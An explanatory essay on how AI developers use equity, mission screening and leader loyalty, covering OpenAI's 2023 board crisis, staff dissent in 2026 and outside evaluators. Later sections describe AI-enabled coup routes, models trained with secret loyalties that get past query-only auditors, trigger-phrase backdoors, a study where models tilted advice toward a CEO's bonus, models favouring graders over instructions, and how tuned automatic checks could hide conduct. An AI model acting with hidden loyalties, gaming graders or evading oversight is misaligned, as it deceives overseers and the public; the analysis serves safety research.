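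Large share sales have since weakened the financial hold on people who want to speak. In October 2025, more than 600 current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares, and about 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each, according to *OpenAI's $6.6B Tender* (2026), a newsletter from Augment, a company that trades private shares. The others therefore sold an average of about $8 million each. An employee cannot lose units she has already sold. If the engineer had sold $1 million of units before she resigned under the old papers, refusing to sign would have put only $500,000 of vested equity at risk instead of $1.5 million, and she would have had savings to live on.

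The same sales can also persuade people to stay. *AI liquidity* (Wilson 2026), a report for human resources managers, describes them as a way to relieve the frustration of staff who are rich only on paper. Unvested equity is worth more to an employee who can expect to sell it within a year, and rising prices add to the effect. Anthropic's valuation went from $58 billion before its first buyback in May 2025 to $900 billion about a year later. Before dilution, that would turn $500,000 of unvested equity into nearly $8 million, a strong reason not to resign or be dismissed. A fall in the price would have the opposite effect, as Dessein and Garicano expect of start-ups that pay in shares.

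Equity has the strongest hold on recent recruits, who have most of theirs still to vest, and the weakest on long-serving staff who have already sold a lot. The long-serving staff are also likely to know more about how the company is run. Some have recently resigned from OpenAI and Anthropic over safety despite the money. OpenAI filed draft papers for a stock market listing in June 2026. After a listing, and usually a few months' wait, staff could sell vested shares without the company's permission, but they would still have to stay to earn the rest.

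## How can hiring for a mission be told from hiring for loyalty to a leader?

An engineer who stays at an AI developer until her equity vests may believe in its purpose, admire its chief executive or want the money, and nobody can tell which from her ordinary work. Mission alignment is commitment to an organisation's stated purpose, which can require her to oppose the leader, while personal loyalty requires her to follow the leader whatever he decides. The two lead to different behaviour only when the leader departs from the purpose or is replaced.

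| What happens | Staff committed to the mission | Staff loyal to the leader | Staff there for the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leader follows the stated purpose | Work willingly | Work willingly | Work for the pay |
| The leader abandons the purpose | Object, refuse or resign | Go along | Go along while the pay holds |
| A new leader keeps the purpose | Stay | Tend to leave, perhaps to follow the old leader | Stay while the pay holds |

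People mix these motives, and they may disagree about what the purpose requires. OpenAI's stated purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as people at most work, benefits all of humanity. Almost any decision by a chief executive can be defended as serving that purpose.

### Why employers want staff who share a purpose

Besley and Ghatak (2005), in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, model an employer who cannot observe how hard an employee works and so pays her a bonus b only if the project succeeds. Success is worth π to the employer. If the employee cares about the mission, she also gets satisfaction from success, worth θ to her. Her effort, which equals the chance of success, is b + θ. The employer gains π − b with probability b + θ, so the best bonus for the employer is b = (π − θ)/2.

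Suppose success is worth $600,000 to the employer, and the employee's cost of effort rises with the square of the chance of success, so that a 10 percent chance costs $5,000 and a 20 percent chance costs $20,000.

| What success is worth to the employee, apart from pay | Best bonus | Chance of success | Employer's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $300,000 | 30% | $90,000 |
| $100,000 | $250,000 | 35% | $122,500 |
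| $300,000 | $150,000 | 45% | $202,500 |

The employer pays the committed employee half as much, gets more work from her and has less need to watch her. But if rivals bid for staff, and either employee could get a job elsewhere worth $125,000 to her after the cost of her effort, the employer must match it. Both then work equally hard, with a 50 percent chance of success, though the employer must offer the uncommitted one a bonus of $500,000 and the committed one $200,000. AI developers are probably closer to this second case, because they compete fiercely for researchers, so a shared purpose mainly saves them money.

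The model does not distinguish devotion to a mission from devotion to a leader, because Besley and Ghatak include "who the principal is" among the things that can make staff care about success. A researcher devoted to the company's purpose and one devoted to its founder have the same θ. The model also assumes that employers can see what applicants care about, but an applicant who wants the salary has a reason to claim to care about the mission.

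### Four tests and how they mislead

Outsiders cannot read motives, but they can check how a company treats its purpose and its critics. One sign of hiring for a mission is a written purpose that binds the leader, though employers can also use such a document merely to attract recruits. The twelve former OpenAI employees who asked to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit wrote that the company's nonprofit structure had been a critical condition of their joining, according to The Decoder. *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) reports that one of them, Todor Markov, declared the company's charter "a smoke screen" that had attracted idealistic people without restraining the company. Markov had moved to Anthropic, a competitor, but much of his savings was in OpenAI equity, so he stood to lose money if the lawsuit succeeded. OpenAI replied that it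 would keep its nonprofit and that its mission would stay the same.

The second test is whether dissenters are promoted or dismissed. Outsiders rarely know why someone was dismissed, as the disputes at xAI and OpenAI show. Promotions can also mislead. Sadat replaced a war minister who thought Egypt was not ready to fight with one who had thought the same but followed orders. A company could likewise promote a critic who always gives in eventually.

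Leaders who want personal loyalty also tend to appoint people from their own past. But British admirals who promoted their relatives often did so because they knew which of them were good. A shared past can also reflect a shared purpose. Seven former OpenAI leaders, who had left partly because they disagreed with the company's direction, founded Anthropic together. Their history together doesn't show whether they were following Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, or views they shared.

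Staff who serve a mission need someone to appeal to when the leader abandons it, such as an independent board, a regulator or a court. Board members may have the formal power to overrule the leader but owe their seats to that leader. Even an independent board can lose a dispute with the leader, as OpenAI's did in 2023 when it fired Sam Altman and he returned as chief executive within days.

### Why did OpenAI's staff threaten to leave?

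On Friday 17 November 2023 the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Helen Toner, one of the directors, later testified in Musk's lawsuit that the board had acted on a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, confirmed that he had written the board a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Altman rejected this description of him when he testified.

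By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned and reinstated Altman, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Altman returned within days.

The signatures are weak evidence of trust in Altman, although personal loyalty would explain why the signatories were ready to leave a nonprofit-controlled company with a charter and work for him inside an ordinary corporation. Sutskever and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, both signed despite serious doubts about him. Sutskever testified that he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports Murati's testimony that Altman would say one thing to one person and the opposite to another.

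Staff also had a lot of money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging a sale of staff shares at a valuation of more than $80 billion and a collapse would have made their equity nearly worthless. Their threat to leave was fairly safe, since the signatories wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone. According to The American Bazaar, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that within 24 hours of the firing the company had completed the legal work for a new subsidiary to hire Altman and possibly many others. He put the cost at nearly $25 billion, though staff would not have known that figure.

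Some people must have signed out of solidarity as the day went on. Fortune (2023) reported more than 500 signatures early on. By then, anyone who refused faced being left in a half-empty company, so the last 200 signatures are weaker evidence of what people believed than the first 100.

The signatories said they acted because they distrusted the board. They accused the directors of undermining the mission and of giving no evidence for their allegations against Altman. They also objected to the board replacing Murati as interim chief executive within two days, according to InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*. An employee who cared only about the charter could reasonably doubt that directors who explained so little were defending it.

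Fear for the company and distrust of the board probably explain most of the signatures, since they also explain why Altman's critics signed. Loyalty to Altman surely moved many people, but nobody can say how many. If the board had published its evidence and preserved the share sale, the number of people still threatening to leave would have been a much better measure of that loyalty.

Both sides claimed to be protecting the mission. Whatever their motives, the staff defeated the only body inside OpenAI that could have enforced its charter against the chief executive.

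### The critics who left

Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, six months after the staff revolt. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI then disbanded the team they had led together, which worked on controlling advanced AI, and that Leike joined Anthropic. By spring 2025, Murati and all but one of the directors who voted to remove Altman had left OpenAI, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*.

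At least Leike's departure looks like mission alignment, because he gave his reasons in public and went on to do similar work elsewhere. Murati's is harder to interpret, since she went on to found her own AI company. People also leave companies that claim to hire for safety. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that researchers who worked on safeguards quit both OpenAI and Anthropic within about a week in February 2026, publicly warning about the risks.

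Several of the twelve former employees who wanted to file the brief in Musk's case also joined other former researchers and outside experts in an open letter urging state attorneys general to stop the nonprofit from losing control of OpenAI, Fortune reported. The judge later refused the brief, finding that it did not help with the legal questions then before the court. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control, saying it had decided this after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The attorneys general could legally block the change, so they probably influenced the decision more than the letter did.

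### Anthropic, xAI and Meta

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose against profit. In Delaware, where it is registered, generally only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty. In 2023 Anthropic also described a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose a growing share of its directors, eventually a majority. The trust gives staff someone other than the chief executive to appeal to, as OpenAI's nonprofit board did in 2023. But a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent. The trustees are also not known to have tried to remove a chief executive. When OpenAI's board tried to do so, it proved weaker than its formal powers suggested.

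Anthropic has asked candidates on its application forms why they want to work there, and told them it values the answer highly. This screens for commitment to the mission, but it relies on what applicants choose to write. The founders also wrote the mission, so a candidate who shares it will probably share their interpretation of it.

There is much less evidence about how xAI chooses its staff. xAI was also a public benefit corporation until 2024, according to Nevada company records. Court testimony covers Musk's earlier years at OpenAI. Altman testified that when the co-founders asked Musk what would happen to his control of OpenAI if he died, he said perhaps it should pass to his children. OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) adds that Altman called Musk's exit in 2018 a morale boost for staff who disliked his "hardcore" approach. An OpenAI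 employee testified that Musk called him a "jackass" when he questioned Musk's AGI plans on safety grounds, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026). All three stories came from Musk's opponents in the case. If true, they suggest that he wanted control and disliked being challenged, but they don't show whom he hires now.

Nobody at Meta can appeal over Mark Zuckerberg's head, because he holds a majority of the shareholder votes and the board cannot overrule him if he insists. Money seems to have been the main attraction for the AI researchers Meta recruited in 2025, when competition between developers drove the largest pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. Besley and Ghatak would expect a company whose mission attracts few researchers to pay them more, though Meta also had to pay more because it was trying to catch up.

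### Staff pressure in 2026

In 2026 some OpenAI staff campaigned against the politics of their own president, Greg Brockman, which suggests that the company had not kept only loyalists after 2024. Brockman and his wife had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a US political committee that can spend unlimited sums) that opposes stricter AI rules. In May, staff pressed the global affairs chief about the company's links to the group at a tense meeting, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. On 1 June OpenAI published a post distancing itself from the group, after Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had previewed the post to employees, as Lovely (2026) reports in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*.

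Seven OpenAI employees also gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a rival to the super PAC network Leading the Future that backs candidates who want stricter safety rules (Fearn, 2026, *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*). Leading the Future had announced more than $100 million in backing. OpenAI workers' donations matched Anthropic's position (Pho and Waldron, 2026, *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's*). By the end of September, Brockman had dropped a plan to give Leading the Future another $25 million (Curi, 2026, *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*). OpenAI had also backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, an independent auditing bill in California.

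OpenAI staff say they pushed the company towards these positions. A company spokesperson welcomed the internal debate but said the policy followed from how quickly OpenAI's technology was advancing. Executives were also responding to a public backlash against AI, so the company may already have been moving in the direction staff wanted. Altman and Amodei both called for slower AI development in September, according to NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). When an employee and the chief executive both argue for caution, we can't tell whether she would follow him if they disagreed.

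The researchers' freedom to speak may also depend on how hard they are to replace. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives must prioritise safety and accept regulation to keep their best researchers. The way the companies treat dissenting staff in support or sales, who are easier to replace, would be better evidence of tolerance.

On 1 October OpenAI fired three researchers who had regularly posted about AI safety in the preceding weeks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* (2026). OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information in a matter involving an outside organisation that evaluates AI, and had broken the "deep level of trust" that safety work needs. This is hard to call a purge of critics, since more than 1,000 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had signed a petition for slower development, and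 mass dismissals did not follow. But firing three well-known critics may frighten others, whatever the reason.

Anthropic's best-known dissenter, Jacob Coxon, resigned in September and publicly attacked the company's safety practices. Several colleagues who still worked there endorsed his criticism, which suggests they thought they could contradict their leaders without losing their jobs. Whether they were right depends on what happens to their careers over the next few years.

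On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* on internal debates at the two companies, citing more than two dozen sources. Many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest models. Some want to keep future models for internal use, and others want to stop training new ones. Researchers and other employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profit over safety.

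OpenAI answered that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may hold back even when this costs it money. Anthropic had already delayed early training of one recent model to improve security.

These employees were judging their leaders by the stated purpose, as staff committed to a mission would. But they described what they feared executives would do, and because they spoke anonymously, it is hard to know how widely colleagues share their view. A clearer test would come if an executive ordered the release of a model that the safety staff had judged dangerous. The public could then see who objected, who went along and what happened to the objectors.

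### When everyone shares the same mission

Hiring for a mission has drawbacks even when the leader never betrays the mission. Besley and Ghatak point out that matching staff to a purpose makes an organisation conservative, because people who joined for one purpose resist changing it. Staff chosen this way may also overlook the same things.

If five reviewers examine a new AI model and each independently notices half of its dangers, about 3 percent of the dangers escape all five. But if the reviewers think alike, so that none of them would ever think to look for one fifth of the dangers and each notices half of the rest, more than 22 percent escape. Hiring ten more reviewers of the same kind cannot bring that figure below 20 percent.

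People who think nobody should build such models seldom apply to AI developers, and companies that screen for concern about safety may reject people who think the dangers are exaggerated. Those who are hired are likely to agree that a careful company should be among the leaders, which is the assumption an outsider might most want to question. Some insiders now want to stop training models, which suggests that the screening doesn't fix their views permanently. But no study seems to have measured such blind spots at AI developers, and the staff's wide agreement about the dangers is not independent evidence that they are right.

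Staff chosen for loyalty to a leader are likely to share the leader's blind spots, and they have a reason to keep quiet about dangers they notice. Brockman's colleagues largely agreed with one another about AI safety, but they still told him he was wrong.

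## Does the loyalty–competence trade-off apply to AI developers?

OpenAI employees who opposed Brockman risked their jobs at most, and Brockman lost only an argument about donations. Officers who oppose a dictator can be killed, and so can a dictator who trusts the wrong officer. The models of why a ruler might prefer a less able subordinate depend on these life-and-death stakes, so they apply only partly to companies. They fit researchers badly, but directors and safety staff rather better. The comparison could also become outdated, because a leader whose AI systems were both able and loyal would no longer have to choose between competence and loyalty.

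### Rulers and chief executives

| Assumption | Ruler | Leader of an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| What betrayal means | Joining a plot, hiding one, or standing aside in an uprising | Leaving for a rival, going to a regulator or the press, voting to dismiss the leader |
| Who can remove the leader | Whoever commands enough soldiers in the capital | Usually a board or a majority of shareholder votes |
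| Punishments | Prison, exile, death | Dismissal, loss of unvested equity, a lawsuit |
| Contracts | Nobody can hold the ruler to a promise | Courts enforce promises on both sides |
| Moving to a rival | Treason | A common career step, often with a rise in pay |

In the 2011 vizier model, an able adviser is dangerous because he can tell which plots will win. A researcher at an AI developer has little use for that skill, because if she leaves for a competitor, she collects her new salary whether or not her old employer prospers. The models by Zakharov and by Dessein and Garicano fit her better. In both, able people are less attached to their leader because others want to hire them.

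Skill at training models doesn't help anyone take control of an AI company. A general can use his army to overthrow a ruler, but a chief scientist who wants to replace the chief executive needs votes on the board. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, voted to remove Sam Altman in November 2023, but Altman returned because nearly all the staff threatened to leave. A leader who fears removal therefore has more reason to choose loyal directors than to avoid talented engineers. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes at Meta, so neither directors nor engineers could easily remove him.

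Milder punishments further weaken the case for hiring less able people. In Egorov and Sonin's 2026 model, a punishment worth ten wages made the least able adviser 34 times as expensive to bribe as the most able. If a failed traitor can lose only his wage and unvested equity worth two more wages, the same formula gives a ratio of 10. A chief executive who hires the less able candidate still gains some safety in this model, but much less than a dictator does.

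Because courts enforce contracts, a company can keep able people without relying on their loyalty. A company that withholds vested shares can expect a lawsuit, whereas a dictator's deputy can't sue if he is denied the fortune and quiet retirement he was promised. Shares also keep their value under a new chief executive, provided the company does well, so by Paine's logic their owners have little reason to fight for the old one. OpenAI's staff were an exception in November 2023 because they feared Altman's removal would wreck the company.

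California, where most of the large American developers are based, voids nearly all contracts that stop an employee from joining a competitor. Britain does not, and Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had kept some London staff from joining rival firms for up to a year. Researchers are paid during that delay and can still move once it ends.

### Where could a weak loyalist survive?

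A company that fills its research teams with loyal but mediocre people will release worse models than its competitors, and customers and staff will notice within months. In theory, competition should therefore discourage such appointments in research. It should discourage them much less on boards and in security or safety oversight, where a weak appointee can look as good as a strong one for years.

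Suppose a serious accident has a 1 percent chance of happening each year under good oversight and a 5 percent chance under poor oversight. Five years would pass without an accident 95 percent of the time under good oversight and 77 percent of the time under poor oversight. An observer who began by thinking good and poor oversight equally likely would, after five years without an accident, put the chance of poor oversight at 45 percent, and so would have learned almost nothing.

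There is some evidence for the prediction about research. In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models to a disappointing reception. By that summer Zuckerberg had paid $14.3 billion for a stake in the data company Scale AI, brought in its founder, Alexandr Wang, to run a new laboratory, and offered very large sums to researchers at rival firms. Nobody could have forced Zuckerberg to do this, and most of the recruits had no history with him. Wang was better known as an entrepreneur than as a researcher, so Zuckerberg didn't choose him purely for research skill, but he wasn't rewarding long service either.

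There is hardly any evidence for the prediction about oversight, and OpenAI's record is mixed. When the company set up a safety committee in May 2024, Altman sat on it, so he helped oversee his own decisions until he left it that September. In the meantime, the board had added Paul Nakasone, a retired general who was qualified to oversee security, having run the US National Security Agency. No study seems to have compared the qualifications of AI developers' directors or safety managers with their ties to the chief executive.

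It is easier to show that judgements about safety stay in doubt for a long time. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, examined Anthropic's August 2026 account of the risks of automating AI research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of a catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Nothing suggests that loyalists wrote Anthropic's report, and competent people can disagree about where such a threshold lies. But the doubt became public only when outsiders with access to private data raised it, almost four months after the date of the models.

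### The willing staff that a leader needs

A company leader who wanted political power, and not just a compliant board, would need many people to cooperate, as any coup plotter does. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that this need has been one of the main protections against coups. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, a small group could act without their consent.

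They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could deploy AI systems with singular loyalty, which obey one person or a few leaders instead of the law, perhaps in an army that was replacing soldiers with machines. Someone could plant a secret loyalty in systems that appear to serve everyone, so that they favour one person or group. Or a few people could have sole use of AI much better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion or hacking. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), an interview on the AXRP podcast, Davidson discusses coups from inside government separately from those mounted by a company.

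A company's leaders are well placed to attempt the second route. The models they build today help to build the next ones, so a hidden loyalty could pass from each model to its successors. Armies and ministries would then buy these models without knowing about the loyalty. For now, the leaders would need skilled engineers to help with such a plan, or would have to get it past them.

As a rough calculation, if fifty people must know about a secret project and each independently has a 10 percent chance of exposing it, the chance that at least one does is more than 99 percent. A leader who picks fifty loyalists, each with only a 2 percent chance of exposing it, lowers the risk to 64 percent but probably gets worse engineers. A leader who has AI do most of the work and needs only ten ordinary colleagues faces about the same risk, 65 percent. With three colleagues, it falls to 27 percent. Real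 people don't decide independently, since one person's objection can encourage others, but replacing staff with AI could protect secrecy as well as choosing staff for loyalty.

### Why a loyal AI system would end the trade-off

Ability makes a human subordinate dangerous because he has interests of his own. He can judge which plot will win, take his skills to the next ruler, or seek the throne himself. An AI system that was reliably loyal only to the leader could not be bribed and would have no career to pursue after the leader's fall, so the leader could have a perfectly informed adviser without the risk of betrayal.

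Rulers would also no longer be short of able, loyal subordinates. A ruler who relies on a community of trust soon runs out of able relatives, but a company can run as many copies of a model as its computers allow, all with the same loyalty. A ruler would then not have to give up any competence to guard against coups, because the same system could be both the best general and the safest.

But someone has to train the system, and the leader has to trust that person. An engineer who can make a model secretly loyal to the chief executive can also make it secretly loyal to the engineer. A more able engineer would be better at doing this and hiding it, so the leader would still have a reason to prefer a less able one. The trade-off would shrink to the few people who control training, and would vanish only if AI took over their work too.

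*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances the interests of a particular actor, such as an executive at an AI company, without disclosing this to operators, auditors or users. The paper reports that researchers can already train such loyalties into models with public weights, in a form that gets past auditors who only question the model and read its answers. These demonstrations are much simpler than a system that could plan a coup.

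Kwon and colleagues also mention a widely used model that regularly consulted one individual's views before answering some political questions. The description fits Grok 4, the xAI model that users caught looking up Elon Musk's posts in July 2025. xAI said that when someone asked Grok for its opinion, it reasoned that it had none and looked up what the company or Musk had said. If that is right, nobody deliberately gave the model this habit, and anyone who read the model's reasoning could see it.

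An experiment published in November 2026 suggests that an office hierarchy alone can produce a mild form of loyalty in AI models. In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) asked eight models to advise a fictional company on whether to cut spending, for instance on a $75,000 research programme. The chief executive would get a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million. In some trials the forecast was just above this target, and in others it was $30,000 short, so that a cut would secure the bonus. The instructions always told the model to be objective and differed only in two sentences, which said whether it reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor.

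When the bonus was at stake, models reporting to the chief executive recommended cutting a further 8.1 percent of the budget on average, compared with 4.3 percent for models reporting to the auditor and 3.5 percent for those reporting to the board. Reporting to the chief executive therefore added about 4 percentage points, or roughly $3,000 on the research programme, though the difference from the auditor alone was only marginally significant. The extra effect disappeared when the decision could not affect the bonus. A follow-up with four models is better evidence that the reporting line matters. The shift was 12.2 points when the bonus went to the model's own supervisor and 4.2 when it went to another executive.

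Three of the eight models showed no significant response to the bonus. So and Imas chose the panel partly to include models they expected to differ, and several were small or already old when the trials ran in April 2026, so the average is weak evidence about the best current systems. The effect is also far from obedience in a coup. It looks more like the "yes men" problem, and no threat or pay was needed to produce it.

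### How much of the staff's work has AI taken over?

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's data, Anthropic's model Claude "led" about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means that the AI does most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent of the work.

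These figures are less reliable than they look. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and other internal documents, then had Claude study how people did them and a separate copy of Claude grade how automated they were. Nothing the company measured reached the highest grade, in which AI works with no human involved. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that it is handing a growing share of development to AI but does not yet have a system that could design its own successor alone.

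Outside evidence points in the same direction. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier pace. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). But the gain came mainly from AI helping researchers. According to Globaia's summary of the findings, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model.

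A leader with bad intentions would still need those researchers, who are the people best able to spot a planted loyalty. The rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months is a reason to doubt that this need will last long. It would be wrong to extrapolate from that rise, though, because the remaining work may be the hardest to hand over.

Supervision of the AI workers is itself largely automatic. Anthropic's systems check agents' actions before they happen, and that August they blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or roughly 21,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which around 50 go to a human reviewer. That may be a sensible use of people's time, but if someone adjusted the automatic checks to overlook a certain kind of conduct, few human reviewers would be likely to see it.

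### Do AI systems obey?

An AI system that refuses an improper order protects the public just as an employee who refuses does. A company that builds its own AI workers does not automatically get loyal ones, because training can teach a model to put something else ahead of the company's wishes.

*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), joint work between OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found that as training by reward goes on, models can increasingly favour what they think the grader wants over users' instructions and the stated preferences of OpenAI's leaders. A chief executive could not rely on such a model to be loyal. But a chief executive who decided what the grader rewarded might get something close to loyalty, at least for as long as the model expected to be graded. A leader whose models refused orders could also try to train the refusals away,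 so refusals protect the public only while someone else can check the training.

### Can staff and outsiders find a hidden loyalty?

Engineers can read a model's training data, study its internal workings and run a copy through thousands of invented situations, so an AI system is potentially easier to vet than any officer. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary of the paper by Kwon and colleagues, explains that hidden loyalties differ in what triggers them and in how freely the model then chooses its actions. A model that waits for a secret phrase and then does one fixed thing is hard to catch by testing, because testers are unlikely to guess the phrase. One that uses its own judgement to help its master in many situations would be far more useful in a coup, but would presumably reveal its loyalty more often.

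All of this depends on who may look. The demonstrations that Kwon and colleagues cite got past auditors who could only question the model, so outsiders need deeper access. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that developers:

- write rules for their models that forbid helping anyone seize power illegally, and have several independent groups test whether the models keep to them
- audit models for hidden loyalties, including the training data and the code used to train them
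- keep security tight enough to stop even senior executives from tampering with a model or using one with its safeguards removed
- publish what their models can do and how they are using their computing power
- share their most capable systems with several independent organisations, so that no small group has them alone.

They add that governments should buy military AI from more than one supplier and let no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. This is coup-proofing directed against the leader, and it may have some of the same drawbacks, since forces under divided control coordinate badly.

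Systems that obey the law rather than a person also have drawbacks, which Davidson discusses in the AXRP interview. An obvious one is that a leader who can rewrite the law or pack the courts could command such systems legally.

### The outside assessors of autumn 2026

Both Anthropic and OpenAI let outside evaluators into their offices in autumn 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team would have access like an employee's. Its conditions for independence included that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine, so the company would not have the financial hold over them that it has over its own staff. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors.

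| Assessor and company | Arrangement | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, company equipment, employee-like access | Require redaction of certain sensitive findings, but not block publication |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, access limited to agreed subjects | Set the scope; Apollo may tell the public about its limits |
| Transluce at OpenAI | On site for six weeks, reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests | Set the scope |

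Anthropic's earlier terms for outside review were weaker. When Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, they worked only from the company's internal risk report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review. It made no redactions, and its comments led to only minor changes. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the new terms include no veto, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that the company can still require redactions.

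In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. This is a fair reason for a company with competitors. METR was free to state its main conclusions and to disclose the redactions, but readers still have to take those conclusions largely on trust. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

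OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, said the company would give outside researchers "employee level" access, but its pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), a commentary on the agreements, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors and considers what they will study valuable, but argues that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge of 12 September. The agreements also include notice periods before assessors can publish.

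The announced work mostly concerns models that go wrong by themselves. Apollo will study whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' controls, whether training encourages this and whether anyone could detect it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model games its scoring. Some of the same tests might expose a loyalty planted by an executive, but finding it would probably also require searching the training data and code and asking who had changed them. Neither announcement mentions such a search.

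Six visitors cannot see as much as a workforce of thousands. Both companies also invited their assessors and could decline to renew the arrangement. The assessors would have little warning of a secret project unless an employee told them where to look. METR's study of Anthropic relied partly on about fifteen interviews with staff, and the protocols at OpenAI include conversations with employees.
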